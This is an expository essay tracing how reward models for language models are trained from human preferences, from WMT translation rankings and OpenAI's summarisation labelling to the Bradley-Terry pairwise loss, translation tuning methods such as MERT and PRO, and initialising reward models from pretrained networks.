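Ranking became the preferred method early on because annotators in 2007 agreed more, both with each other and with themselves, when they ranked translations than when they scored them. Ranking also saves effort, since an annotator who ranks five translations compares ten pairs after reading the source sentence once. WMT's *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation* (2016) reports that 150 annotators spent 939 hours on that year's rankings and produced 542,000 pairwise judgements. This total includes extra judgements because annotators ranked each distinct translation once, and WMT credited the result to every system that had produced it. Ziegler's labellers picked only the best of four continuations, which gave three pairwise judgements each time.

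But agreement was still poor. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) pointed out that annotators who saw the same pair of translations twice often contradicted themselves. WMT tried direct assessment alongside ranking in 2016 and made it the official method in 2017, largely because a score out of 100 is easier to interpret and compare than a place in a ranking.

The change suited WMT's purpose better than it would have suited reward learning. WMT averages each system's scores over many sentences, so the effects of harsh annotators and difficult sentences largely cancel out if every system gets a similar share of both. A reward model has to learn which of two responses to one prompt is better. If a harsh annotator scores one response and a generous annotator scores the other, the difference between the annotators still affects that comparison.

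Since 2024, WMT's annotators have marked each minor or major error before giving a score. In *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) report that this method separated the systems into 37% more distinguishable groups than the previous one, with half as many annotations.

Side-by-side judging is returning. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators mark errors in Japanese translations of English texts and score them, seeing between one and four translations of a text at once. With three translations instead of one, the time per passage fell from 78 seconds to 54, and the average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17, but annotators were not clearly more consistent with themselves. The researchers suggest that an error in one translation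 helps people notice errors in the others, and that people save time by reading the source only once. WMT (2026) announced contrastive evaluation as one of the year's largest changes.

In the same experiment, Zouhar and colleagues found that all ten sets of translations had average scores 5 to 11 points higher when annotators saw two at a time than when they saw one, which casts doubt on how absolute a score out of 100 is. The order of the systems changed little. In *20 Years of WMT*, a talk on WMT's first twenty years, Koehn (2025) still listed "struggling with inter-annotator agreement" among the lessons.

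### Ratings or comparisons

Kreutzer and colleagues directly compared ratings with pairwise judgements for reward learning. Sixteen students rated 800 translations from one to five, and fourteen others saw the same translations as 400 pairs and chose the better one or marked no preference. A quarter of the items appeared twice, which showed how consistent each rater was. The researchers measured reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

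| Reliability (alpha) | Five-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, ratings standardised | 0.28 | – |
| Raters with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between raters, only the most self-consistent kept | 0.51 (8 raters, standardised) | 0.39 (5 raters) |

Standardising means subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the spread of that rater's scores, so that scores from harsh and generous raters can be compared. Pairwise choices have no equivalent adjustment. The students who compared pairs were more consistent with themselves, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. They also found their task slightly easier, rating it 5.7 on a scale where 10 meant very easy, compared with 4.8 for the five-point task. They struggled mainly with pairs of similar or equally bad translations. A "no preference" answer also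 leaves it unclear whether both translations are good or both are bad.

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained one reward model on standardised ratings and another on pairwise comparisons. The model trained on ratings ranked translations in closer agreement with an automatic measure that counts the edits needed to reach a human reference. Using it as the reward improved the translation system by more than one BLEU point. The result may favour ratings a little, because that model learned from 800 rated translations and the other from 400 pairs, but it does not support the idea that comparisons are always better.

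Ziegler and colleagues also started with ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, but abandoned them. People found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently with numbers, and in artificial tests comparisons were almost as useful as ratings. Two good labellers could also use the scale differently, so their scores needed adjusting before comparison. When most scores were 7 or 8, a careless labeller could get past the quality checks by giving 7s and 8s. Scores also drifted during training, because labellers adjusted their standards as the policy's outputs changed.

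The two teams' findings are compatible, because most of Ziegler's problems could not arise in Kreutzer's Heidelberg study. The students in that study judged a fixed set of translations once, so the researchers could standardise each person's scores afterwards. If the model changes while people rate it, standardising could remove a real improvement along with the labeller's bias. Comparing two outputs from the same point in training avoids this problem.

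WMT's annotators ranked translations every year from 2007 to 2016, and WMT had switched to direct scores before Ziegler and colleagues published their paper in 2019. Neither OpenAI paper cites the rankings. Ziegler and colleagues credit Christiano's games paper, and Stiennon and colleagues cite a 2019 paper on evaluating dialogue systems to support their choice of comparisons. Kreutzer's and Zouhar's teams both mention Louis Thurstone, a psychologist who wrote about comparative judgement in 1927, so psychology may be a distant common source. Judging by the documents alone, though, OpenAI came to use comparisons independently of WMT, and asking people which of two things is better is too obvious an idea to need a source.

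### Sixty thousand labels that taught copying

Ziegler's summarisation experiments showed how badly human comparisons can go wrong. After 60,000 labels, the tuned model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They preferred lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the text, to the tuned model 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news.

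The tuned model was somewhat selective in what it copied. It rarely began by copying an opening such as "hi" or "hello", although the untuned model skipped these as well. Its summaries were also mostly truthful. The researchers checked 30 from each corpus and found that 26 and 29 made only statements that the source supported. For a model trained on the human summaries with ordinary supervised learning, the figures were 8 and 19. That model paraphrased, but it often mixed up names or joined sentences in ways that made them false.

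The instructions required labellers to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. The original model sometimes copied, and was accurate when it did, so training reinforced copying. But this doesn't explain why labellers preferred even lead-3 to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were simply checking whether a summary was copied, which is a quick way to confirm its accuracy.

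Stiennon's later check of the news corpus suggests that the labellers were partly right, since many of its reference summaries were poor. That explanation is much weaker for Reddit. Ziegler's labellers chose lead-3 over the Reddit users' own summaries 97% of the time, whereas simple copying did poorly on Reddit in Stiennon's evaluations. Although the two studies used different filters and lengths, such a large reversal suggests that their labellers applied different standards.

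Agreement rates in the two studies support the same conclusion. Ziegler and colleagues report in their main text that they agreed with labellers on 38% of sentiment choices and 46% of Reddit summaries. Their appendix gives those figures for agreement between labellers, and 44% and 38% for agreement between authors and labellers. The table uses the appendix's figures, which are probably correct because the appendix lists all the rates with their margins of error. Because Ziegler's labellers chose among four texts and Stiennon's between two, the last column rescales each rate so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

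| Who agreed | Observed | By chance | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler: two authors, sentiment | 62% | 25% | 0.49 |
| Ziegler: two authors, Reddit summaries | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
| Ziegler: author and labeller, sentiment | 44% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Ziegler: author and labeller, Reddit summaries | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Stiennon: two researchers | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon: researcher and labeller | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |

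The researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both studies, so judging summaries had not become much easier. The labellers, however, agreed with the researchers much more often than before. They appear to agree with the researchers more than the researchers do with each other, but that difference is within the margin of error. The 77% comes from summaries by one supervised model, for which the team had the most data. Across all the training comparisons, labellers and researchers agreed about 73% of the time.

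### How Stiennon's team retrained the labellers

Ziegler's team had collected labels while the model trained, so a careless labeller's answers could be used to train the reward model before anyone identified the problem. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead, and noted that Jiwei Li and others had reached a similar conclusion about dialogue in 2016. Stiennon and colleagues followed this recommendation, repeatedly sending out a large batch of comparisons and then retraining the reward model on everything collected so far.

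The researchers also managed the labellers directly. They first compared many summaries and discussed their disagreements, then wrote instructions. New labellers, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, went through paid training, where they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were too slow or disagreed too often with the researchers did not continue. The rest were paid by the hour, so they gained nothing by rushing. They could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, during office hours and occasionally on video calls.

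Labellers read each summary before they saw the post and wrote down what they took it to mean. This exposed ambiguities that they might have missed if they had read the post first. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement. Most batches also included comparisons between one early model's summaries and the human ones. A change in the model's win rate over time would probably have meant that the labellers' standards were drifting, but the rate stayed about the same.

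Many of the comparisons were hard even for careful people. In one post, a woman whose mother had left when she was 14 was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary said she had doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party, but she had not expressed any doubt about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law, which left out most of the story. Four labellers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

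Collecting about 65,000 comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time. After adjusting for length, labellers preferred summaries from the larger of the two main models, which had 6.7 billion parameters, to the Reddit users' own about 65% of the time.

Better labels don't fully explain the improvement, because Stiennon's team also used larger models and began reinforcement learning from a model already trained on human summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had tried starting from such a model, which cut the copying of whole sentences to 6% on Reddit and 30% on news. But of the 30 summaries they checked from each dataset, only 11 from Reddit and 20 from news were accurate, and their labellers preferred the version that copied. Stiennon's team probably needed both a model that could paraphrase without making things up and labellers who would reward it for doing so.

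Strict quality control also had limits. The reward model did not improve when the team left out labellers who often disagreed with the researchers, and it got worse when they left out choices made with low confidence. Kreutzer's students had agreed more once the least consistent raters were removed, but higher agreement does not guarantee a better reward model, because a noisy label may still be more useful than no label.

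### Preference data in 2026

Comparisons remain the usual way to collect human judgements. Lambert's book chapter *Preference Data* describes annotators marking how strongly they prefer one response to another, often on a five-point scale. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no middle option, so annotators could not declare a tie. Developers commonly reduce these grades to a choice of the better response before training, as Stiennon's team did. Developers also collect ratings of single responses, but mostly as supplementary information.

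Companies now routinely collect human judgements in batches. Lambert describes a contract worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer and the vendor spend most of the first weeks agreeing on what a good label is, and the buyer expects to discard more of the data from those weeks. Meta collected judgements for Llama 2 in 14 batches. Developers prefer judgements of responses from the model they are training, or from closely related models, because judgements of other models' responses may not cover its particular mistakes. Christiano's team had earlier run into the same problem with the game Pong.

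Human judgements are expensive, so many developers have turned to AI labellers. In UltraFeedback, a widely used open collection, a language model rated several responses to each prompt. Developers then turned the ratings into comparisons by pairing the best-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Some tasks need no judge, since a program can check whether a mathematical answer is right and pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies behind the leading models knows how much of their preference data still comes from people.

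Large open collections of human comparisons exist too, such as NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference. But according to Lambert, no open model has been released with all of its human preference data and a full account of how its developers collected it. Stiennon's team released its comparisons, its instructions and most of its procedure in 2020, so the public arguably knows less now about how this step is done at the largest scale than it did then.

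The newest source is ordinary conversation with chatbots. In 2018, after online shoppers' star ratings had failed, Kreutzer's group turned to signals in the shoppers' search behaviour. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to WildChat, a public collection of conversations, using what people wrote after each response. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no opinion of the response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. A language model sorted the messages into five levels of satisfaction. The team dropped the neutral ones, which left about 186,000 labelled responses, and trained a reward model on the remaining four levels without forming pairs.

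Free feedback of this kind has its own version of the copying problem. People often complain when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, even when the refusal is right. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find unjustified complaints and correct about 572 labels, roughly 0.3% of the total. Without those corrections, the smaller of their two reward models preferred the refusal in only 28.5% of test cases where refusing was right, compared with 90.4% with them. However, it preferred a helpful answer to a harmless request more often without the corrections, in 97% of cases rather than 72%.

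## Turning comparisons into a training loss

To train a reward model on people's choices, developers need a loss, a number that falls as the model's scores get better at predicting those choices. Most use a loss derived directly from the Bradley-Terry model. Translation researchers minimised the same function on pairs of candidate translations in 2011, and had used a version for longer lists of candidates in 2002.

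### From a choice to a loss

Take the score of the response that the labeller chose, subtract the score of the other response, and call the result the margin, m. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of the labeller's choice is 1 / (1 + e^−m). The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, just as a language model's loss on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word:

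loss = −ln[1 / (1 + e^−m)] = ln(1 + e^−m)

The pairwise logistic loss depends on the margin, which is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, for a loss of 0.69. A margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, and a margin of −2 gives 2.13.

Developers reduce the average loss by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Each comparison pushes the margin up with a force of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. The force is therefore nineteen times as great when the model gave that choice a 5% probability (0.95) as when it gave it 95% (0.05).

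Christiano and colleagues used this loss for their games and robots. They counted a tie as half a win for each clip, so the loss was smallest when the two scores were equal, and they left out pairs that the person could not compare. Their assumption that one answer in ten is random also keeps the predicted probability of any answer above 5%, so no single comparison can have a loss of more than about 3. Without it, one careless click on a clip that the model scored ten points below the other would produce a loss of about 10.

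"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also compared two reward networks in simulation, one trained on comparisons and the other on each clip's true total reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, where the team had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

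Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four continuations, so they needed a loss for four scores. If b is the continuation that the labeller picked,

loss = −ln[e^rb / (e^r0 + e^r1 + e^r2 + e^r3)]

The fraction is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. Language models use the same function to produce probabilities for the next token. Suppose the scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0. The model gives the top continuation a 61% chance of being picked, so the loss is 0.49 if the labeller picks it and 1.49 if the labeller picks the runner-up. With only two options, the formula becomes the pairwise logistic loss, which Stiennon and colleagues used a year later. The formula in the 2019 paper is missing its minus sign, so minimising it as printed would train the model to give the labellers' favourites the lowest scores.

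### Log-linear models in translation

Translation systems of the 1990s used the noisy-channel approach, which multiplies a language model's probability by a translation model's. *Discriminative Training and Maximum Entropy Models for Statistical Machine Translation* (Och and Ney, 2002) described three problems with this approach. The product gives the best choice only if both probabilities are correct, and in practice both were rough estimates. There was no straightforward way to add other information. Systems also often did about as well with the translation model reversed, predicting English from French instead of French from English, which the theory could hardly justify.

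Och and Ney proposed a log-linear model instead. It describes each candidate translation e of a sentence f by a list of features, written h1 to hM. A feature can be any number that engineers can compute, such as the logarithm of the language model's probability or the length of the translation in words. Each feature has a weight, λ, and the candidate's score is the weighted sum:

score(e) = λ1 × h1(e, f) + … + λM × hM(e, f)

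P(e | f) = exp(score(e)) / the sum of exp(score) over all candidates

If the only features are the two noisy-channel log-probabilities and both weights are 1, the model picks the same translation as the noisy channel. Och and Ney credit the model to earlier work on natural language understanding, and note that speech recognition researchers routinely weighted their component models in this way.

Och and Ney (2002) trained the weights to raise the probability of the correct translation. They couldn't sum over every possible English sentence, so they summed over an n-best list. The human reference translation might not be on that list, so they treated the candidate with the fewest word errors as correct. The resulting loss uses a softmax over a list of candidates, with one marked as best. Ziegler's team minimised the same kind of loss in 2019, but had people choose the best candidate.

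Och and Ney tested the model on German conversations about appointments and travel, using 276 sentences to set the weights. The system's BLEU score was 43.9 with every weight set to 1 and 49.7 with trained weights. Adding a feature that counted words raised it to 54.1, and two more features raised it to 55.2. Human evaluation also showed an improvement, with the error rate falling from 35.9% to 28.8%.

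### Minimum error rate training

Training with the softmax loss raises the probability of one candidate, but users see only the highest-scoring translation. Och and Ney had suggested optimising the error rate directly, again citing speech recognition. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced a method for doing this, known as MERT, which translation researchers then adopted, usually with BLEU as the measure of quality.

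Gradient descent doesn't work here because BLEU changes only when a different candidate ranks first. A small change to a weight usually leaves BLEU the same, so it doesn't show which direction would improve the score. MERT avoids this problem by changing one weight at a time. As that weight changes, each candidate's score follows a straight line, and the top candidate can change only where two lines cross.

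Neubig and Watanabe (2016) illustrate this in *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* with four candidate translations of one sentence. If γ is the amount added to the weight, the candidates' scores are 2.5 − 0.8γ, 2 − 0.5γ, 1 − 0.2γ and −0.5 + 0.2γ. The first candidate scores highest until γ reaches 1.67, the second from there to 3.33, the third from there to 3.75, and the fourth beyond that. The program therefore has to check only four outputs for this sentence, however finely the weight can be adjusted. It combines the crossing points from all the sentences, picks the range of γ with the best BLEU score, and moves on to another weight.

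The search can easily get stuck at a setting where changing any single weight brings no improvement, so engineers start it from many random points, and results vary from run to run. But MERT was still the most widely used tuning method when Neubig and Watanabe wrote their survey. Its more serious weakness was that it could handle only a couple of dozen features.

### Tuning by ranking pairs

In *Tuning as Ranking*, Hopkins and May (2011) looked for a method that could handle thousands of features and that an engineer could add to an existing MERT system in a few hours. A rival method, MIRA, could already handle that many features but was complicated. They counted 15 papers from the field's main conference in 2010 that tuned with MERT and only one that tuned with MIRA.

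Their method, pairwise ranking optimisation or PRO, tries to put the whole list of candidates in the right order, whereas MERT considers only which one comes first. Write x(A) for candidate A's list of features and w for the list of weights, so that the score is w · x(A), each weight times its feature, added up. Then

w · x(A) > w · x(B) is the same condition as w · (x(A) − x(B)) > 0

Ranking two candidates is therefore the same as classifying the difference between their features. The program subtracts B's features from A's and labels the result positive if A has the higher BLEU score and negative if B does. Any standard program for linear classification can then find the weights. Hopkins and May used one that fits logistic regression, which minimises ln(1 + e^−m), the same loss used to train present-day reward models. They got similar results with a support vector machine, which has a different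 loss, so the logistic loss was convenient but not necessary.

Using every pair of candidate translations would have produced billions of examples, so "Tuning as Ranking" (Hopkins and May, 2011) used a sample. For each sentence, it drew 5,000 pairs at random, dropped those less than 0.05 BLEU apart, and kept the 50 with the largest differences. The aim was to make the system prefer good translations to bad ones, not to teach it fine distinctions.

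Hopkins and May first compared PRO with MERT on an artificial problem with a known answer, a hidden set of weights that each method had to recover. They generated 500 imaginary sentences with 100 candidates each, and gave every candidate random features and a quality score computed from the hidden weights. They varied the number of features from 10 to 1,000. As the number of features grew, MERT's estimates quickly moved away from the hidden weights, while PRO recovered them almost perfectly throughout. With heavy noise added to the features, PRO did worse on the larger problems but still far better than MERT.

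This test suited PRO because the true quality of each candidate was a weighted sum of its features. BLEU is neither a weighted sum of features nor an average over sentences, so PRO has to use an approximation that scores one sentence at a time, while MERT can optimise BLEU itself. The experiments on real translation are therefore a fairer comparison. The table gives BLEU scores on test sentences for two kinds of system, one that translates phrase by phrase and one that uses grammatical structure.

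| System | MERT, 15–19 features | PRO, 15–19 features | PRO, many features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu, phrases | 17.7 | 18.2 | 18.1 (2,250 features) |
| Arabic, phrases | 41.2 | 41.1 | 41.9 (6,333) |
| Chinese, phrases | 22.2 | 22.5 | 22.7 (1,828) |
| Urdu, grammar | 21.4 | 22.2 | 22.8 (277) |
| Arabic, grammar | 39.0 | 39.0 | 40.3 (352) |
| Chinese, grammar | 22.7 | 22.9 | 23.5 (517) |

PRO roughly matched or beat MERT with few features and kept working with many, while MERT's BLEU scores fell to near zero. PRO's final score also varied less over five repeats of the Urdu phrase experiment, with a standard deviation of 0.05, against 0.13 for MERT. The extra features brought only modest gains, from −0.1 to 1.3 points, so the ability to learn thousands of weights was less useful in practice than the synthetic test might suggest.

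### A training step by hand

Hopkins and May illustrate their method with a French sentence, "il ne va pas", and three candidate translations, each with two features and a quality score that stands in for BLEU. If the weights start at [1, 0], only the first feature counts.

| Candidate | Features | Quality | Score at start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "he does not go" | [3, 8] | 0.42 | 3 | 7.48 | 8.32 |
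| "he goes not" | [2, 4] | 0.28 | 2 | 4.10 | 4.38 |
| "she not go" | [6, 1] | 0.12 | 6 | 4.95 | 3.48 |

At the start, the worst translation has the highest score. Subtracting its features from those of the best translation gives [3, 8] − [6, 1] = [−3, 7]. The margin is 1 × (−3) + 0 × 7 = −3, and the loss is ln(1 + e^3), or 3.05. The model gives the right order a probability of only 0.047, so the correction is scaled by 1 − 0.047 = 0.953.

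Gradient descent adds to the weights the difference in features, multiplied by that force and by a step size, here 0.1:

new weights = [1, 0] + 0.1 × 0.953 × [−3, 7] ≈ [0.71, 0.67]

The margin is now 2.52 and the loss 0.08. One step has reversed the order of the two candidates, mostly by giving weight to the second feature, on which the good translation scores much higher.

But "she not go" still scores higher than the better translation, "he goes not". The first step fixed only the pair it used. A second step of the same size, using "he goes not" and "she not go", changes the weights to about [0.43, 0.88] and puts all three candidates in the right order.

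### The same step in a reward model

The last layer of Stiennon's reward model computes the score as a weighted sum of a long list of numbers, which the language model underneath produces from the post and the summary. Gradient descent updates the weights in this layer just as it did in the French example. It multiplies the difference between the two summaries' lists by 1 − p and the step size, then adds the result to the weights. It also adjusts the rest of the network, so these numbers change during training too.

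| | Hopkins and May | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | A translation system's n-best list | Summaries from several models and from people |
| Features | 15 to 6,333, designed by engineers | Computed by a neural network and adjusted in training |
| Judge | BLEU, using reference translations | Paid labellers |
| Close calls | Dropped | Kept |
| Use of the scores | Choosing a translation | Reward for reinforcement learning |

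PRO and OpenAI used surprisingly similar numbers of pairs. For Urdu, PRO used up to 50 pairs for each of 923 sentences, or about 46,000 pairs in each round of tuning. OpenAI's labellers compared about 65,000, but a computer can score the Urdu pairs at almost no cost.

Replacing BLEU with human judges is the more important change. PRO can at best learn to agree with BLEU, whereas a reward model can learn anything that people notice consistently and the network can represent. Hopkins and May also considered small differences in BLEU not worth learning, while OpenAI's team found that close comparisons helped its reward model.

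### Where the loss came from

Hopkins and May took the pairwise approach from learning to rank, a branch of machine learning that trains systems such as search engines to order results. They cite papers by Ralf Herbrich and others (1999) and Chris Burges and others (2005), but not Bradley and Terry.

OpenAI's papers trace the same loss to two sources. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues wrote that it follows the Bradley-Terry model. They also described it as a special case of a rule for human choice that the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard proposed in the 1950s, and compared it to the Elo ratings of chess players. Ziegler and colleagues cited only the 2017 paper for their way of asking people to choose. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their reward modelling approach "was developed in prior work on learning to rank", citing a textbook by Tie-Yan Liu and studies of learning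 from ratings of search results or from users' clicks.

The reward-learning papers' reference lists do not link them to work on tuning translation systems. The 2017 paper cites nothing on translation tuning or learning to rank. The 2019 paper cites neither Och nor Hopkins and May. The 2020 paper cites an article that Och co-wrote with Chin-Yew Lin, but the article is about measuring translation quality, and the paper cites it as a source for ROUGE.

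The best explanation for the pairwise loss is a common source. Hopkins and May name learning to rank as the field behind their method, and so does Stiennon's team. They cite different works, but Liu, who wrote the textbook that Stiennon's team cites, also co-wrote two of the papers that Hopkins and May cite. The timing weakens this explanation, because Christiano and Amodei, who co-wrote the 2020 paper with Stiennon, had already published the loss in 2017. The OpenAI team most likely took the formula from its own earlier work and later credited learning to rank for having developed the approach first.

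Ziegler's loss matches Och and Ney's, but the two were developed independently. Och and Ney built theirs from maximum entropy models, while Ziegler's applies Luce's rule to four options, an obvious extension of what Christiano's team had done with two. The papers also share no arbitrary details that would suggest borrowing. Neither OpenAI paper drops pairs below a threshold or keeps only the 50 most different, as PRO does, and PRO does not assume that one judgement in ten is random, as Christiano's team did.

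Translation researchers had also tried more kinds of loss than OpenAI's papers discuss. Neubig and Watanabe describe margin losses, which require a bigger gap in score when the gap in quality is bigger, and squared-error losses, which train the model to predict the size of the quality gap. Both depend on how much better one candidate is than the other. BLEU supplies that difference for every pair, whereas a bare choice between two summaries shows only which one was preferred.

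### Longer rankings and current practice

If a labeller ranks several responses, developers can split the ranking into pairs or use a loss for the whole list. The usual listwise loss comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. For three responses in the order A, B, C,

P(A, B, C) = [e^rA / (e^rA + e^rB + e^rC)] × [e^rB / (e^rB + e^rC)]

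If three responses score 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability. With only two responses, the model is the same as Bradley-Terry. Ziegler's loss uses only the first factor for a list of four responses, because the labellers picked a winner and did not rank the rest.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using whole rankings because they save labellers' time, as they did at WMT, and because some reinforcement learning algorithms already generate a group of responses to each prompt. It also claims that listwise models learn an absolute scale of reward, while pairwise models learn only differences, but this is wrong for Plackett-Luce. Adding the same constant to every score multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction in the model by the same factor, which leaves the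 probabilities unchanged. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) points out this invariance.

Other evidence on listwise losses is also mixed. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) reports a result by Lee, Yi and Oh that a model can in theory learn more from longer rankings, given the same number of judgements. But in their experiments, splitting the rankings into pairs and using a Bradley-Terry method was faster and worked better. The paper also cites a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that Plackett-Luce is less fragile than Bradley-Terry when preferences are nearly certain, although both are fragile in that case.

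A small example with Bradley-Terry shows this fragility. Suppose that A beats B 99% of the time and C also beats B 99% of the time. A and C must then have equal scores, so the model predicts that each has a 50% chance of beating the other. If A instead beats B 99.9% of the time, the model gives A a 91% chance against C. No labeller has compared A with C, so this prediction depends on a difference of less than one percentage point in A's win rate against B, which would take thousands of comparisons to measure.

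The plain pairwise loss is still standard in practice. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for reward modelling with pairwise data. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) uses it unchanged to train small models that judge a tutor's replies to pupils' mistakes. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, also uses this loss.

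Researchers continue to propose alternatives, such as WILDREWARD. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a more general probabilistic model, under particular assumptions about how rewards are distributed. But the default has changed little since 2017, despite large changes in the models.

### What the scores can't express

Only differences in score affect the loss, so developers have to choose the zero point themselves. Christiano's and Ziegler's teams both rescaled the rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread. Stiennon's team shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, which makes a score easy to interpret. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a summary that scores 1 has a 73% chance of beating a human summary that scores 0. If the spread is also rescaled, as the earlier teams did, a one-point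 gap no longer corresponds to 73%.

A single shift doesn't solve the whole problem, because labellers only compare responses to the same prompt. The loss would not change if the model added five points to every response to a cooking question and subtracted five from every response to a legal question. A higher score for a recipe than for a piece of legal advice is therefore not evidence that people would think the recipe is a better answer.

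The loss also ignores the strength of a preference, although Stiennon's labellers recorded their confidence. A summary that was barely better counted as much as one that was far better. Neubig and Watanabe describe the same weakness in translation, where ranking methods pick a winner even between candidates of nearly equal quality. They point to a 2014 method by Spence Green and others that fits the model to graded targets instead of yes-or-no ones. Christiano applied a simple version of the same idea by counting a tie as half a win for each side, but the formulas in the 2019 and 2020 papers do not account for ties.

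Disagreement between people is harder to represent. Labellers split four to three over the wedding-dress post, with the majority choosing the fuller summary over the accurate one. If the reward model were trained on all seven votes, the loss on that pair would be smallest when the fuller summary scored ln(4/3), or about 0.29 points, higher. That gap would be the same whether the labellers were divided between those who care about coverage and those who care about accuracy, or had all found the summaries almost equally good and more or less guessed.

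Labellers in Stiennon's study agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons. Taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected only one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs. A single label records a clear winner even when the choice is close, but the model can learn from many similar pairs that such choices are close.

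## Starting the reward model from a pretrained language model

The pairwise loss can train any network that turns a text into a number. But a network with random initial weights would have to learn English from the comparisons alone, and even the 65,000 that Stiennon's team collected would be far too few. Developers therefore start from a pretrained language model.

### Replacing the output layer

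Ziegler and colleagues built their reward model from a version of GPT-2 that, at each token, represents the text so far as a list of 1,280 numbers. GPT-2's output layer turns this list into 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The team replaced this layer with one that outputs a single number, a weighted sum of the 1,280 numbers. The new weights start at random values, while the rest of the network comes from the language model.

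The reward is normally computed at the last token, because GPT-2 and its successors process text from left to right and only the last position has access to the whole response. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added an end marker to every text and computed the score there, which made their models more accurate. They suggested that the marker helps because one or two extra words can reverse the meaning of a statement, and without it the network has to infer at each token whether the text is over.

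When Ziegler's team collected labels during training, they trained the reward model 20 times in each run. Each time, they started again from the original language model with a new random layer and made one pass through all the labels collected so far.

This step has hardly changed since. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes reward models made from Qwen3 language models with up to 4 billion parameters, "each with a scalar reward head". *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on commercial chatbots, describes reward models that started from the weights of Llama 3.1 70B. Some researchers keep the original output layer instead of using a scalar head. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses that layer to assign a probability to each possible rating of a response.

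### A borrowing from text classification

Researchers had already used this approach to classify texts. Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, trained recurrent networks either to predict the next word or to read a passage and reproduce it. They then used the resulting weights as the starting point for classifiers. In one experiment, first training a network to reproduce unlabelled Amazon reviews raised its accuracy at classifying Rotten Tomatoes film reviews from 79.7% to 83.3%.

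Three years later, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues did the same with a transformer in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They pretrained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books, added a new output layer for each task and fine-tuned the whole network. Its average score across eight tests was 74.7, compared with 59.9 for the same network without pretraining. The score rose from 30.9 to 82.0 on a test of how similar two sentences are, but only from 53.8 to 56.0 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, which had just 2,490 examples. A pretrained network can therefore still need more than a few thousand labels for some tasks.

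Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they set up their reward model "following" the 2018 paper, and they cited Dai and Le for the general approach. Because the citation is for the method itself and Alec Radford co-wrote both OpenAI papers, we can say they explicitly borrowed the method. The method came from text classification. Radford and colleagues mention earlier pretraining in speech recognition and translation, but only in a list that also includes image classification.

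The 2018 paper also uses a loss very close to Ziegler's. For multiple-choice questions, Radford and colleagues joined the passage, the question and one possible answer into a single text. The network scored each of these texts separately, a softmax turned the scores into probabilities, and training raised the probability of the correct answer. Replacing the correct answer with the labeller's favourite gives the loss that Ziegler's team used for four continuations. In one of the 2018 tests, the model had to choose the right ending to a story from two options, and with two options the loss reduces to the pairwise logistic loss.

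Ziegler and colleagues cite the 2018 paper only for starting from a pretrained language model. It is plausible that they also borrowed its loss, but this is undocumented. The 2018 paper is a much more likely source for the loss than Och and Ney's work on translation. OpenAI had fine-tuned a language model to score competing texts a year before it published its first results with RLHF on language models. The main change was training the scoring model on people's preferences instead of correct answers.

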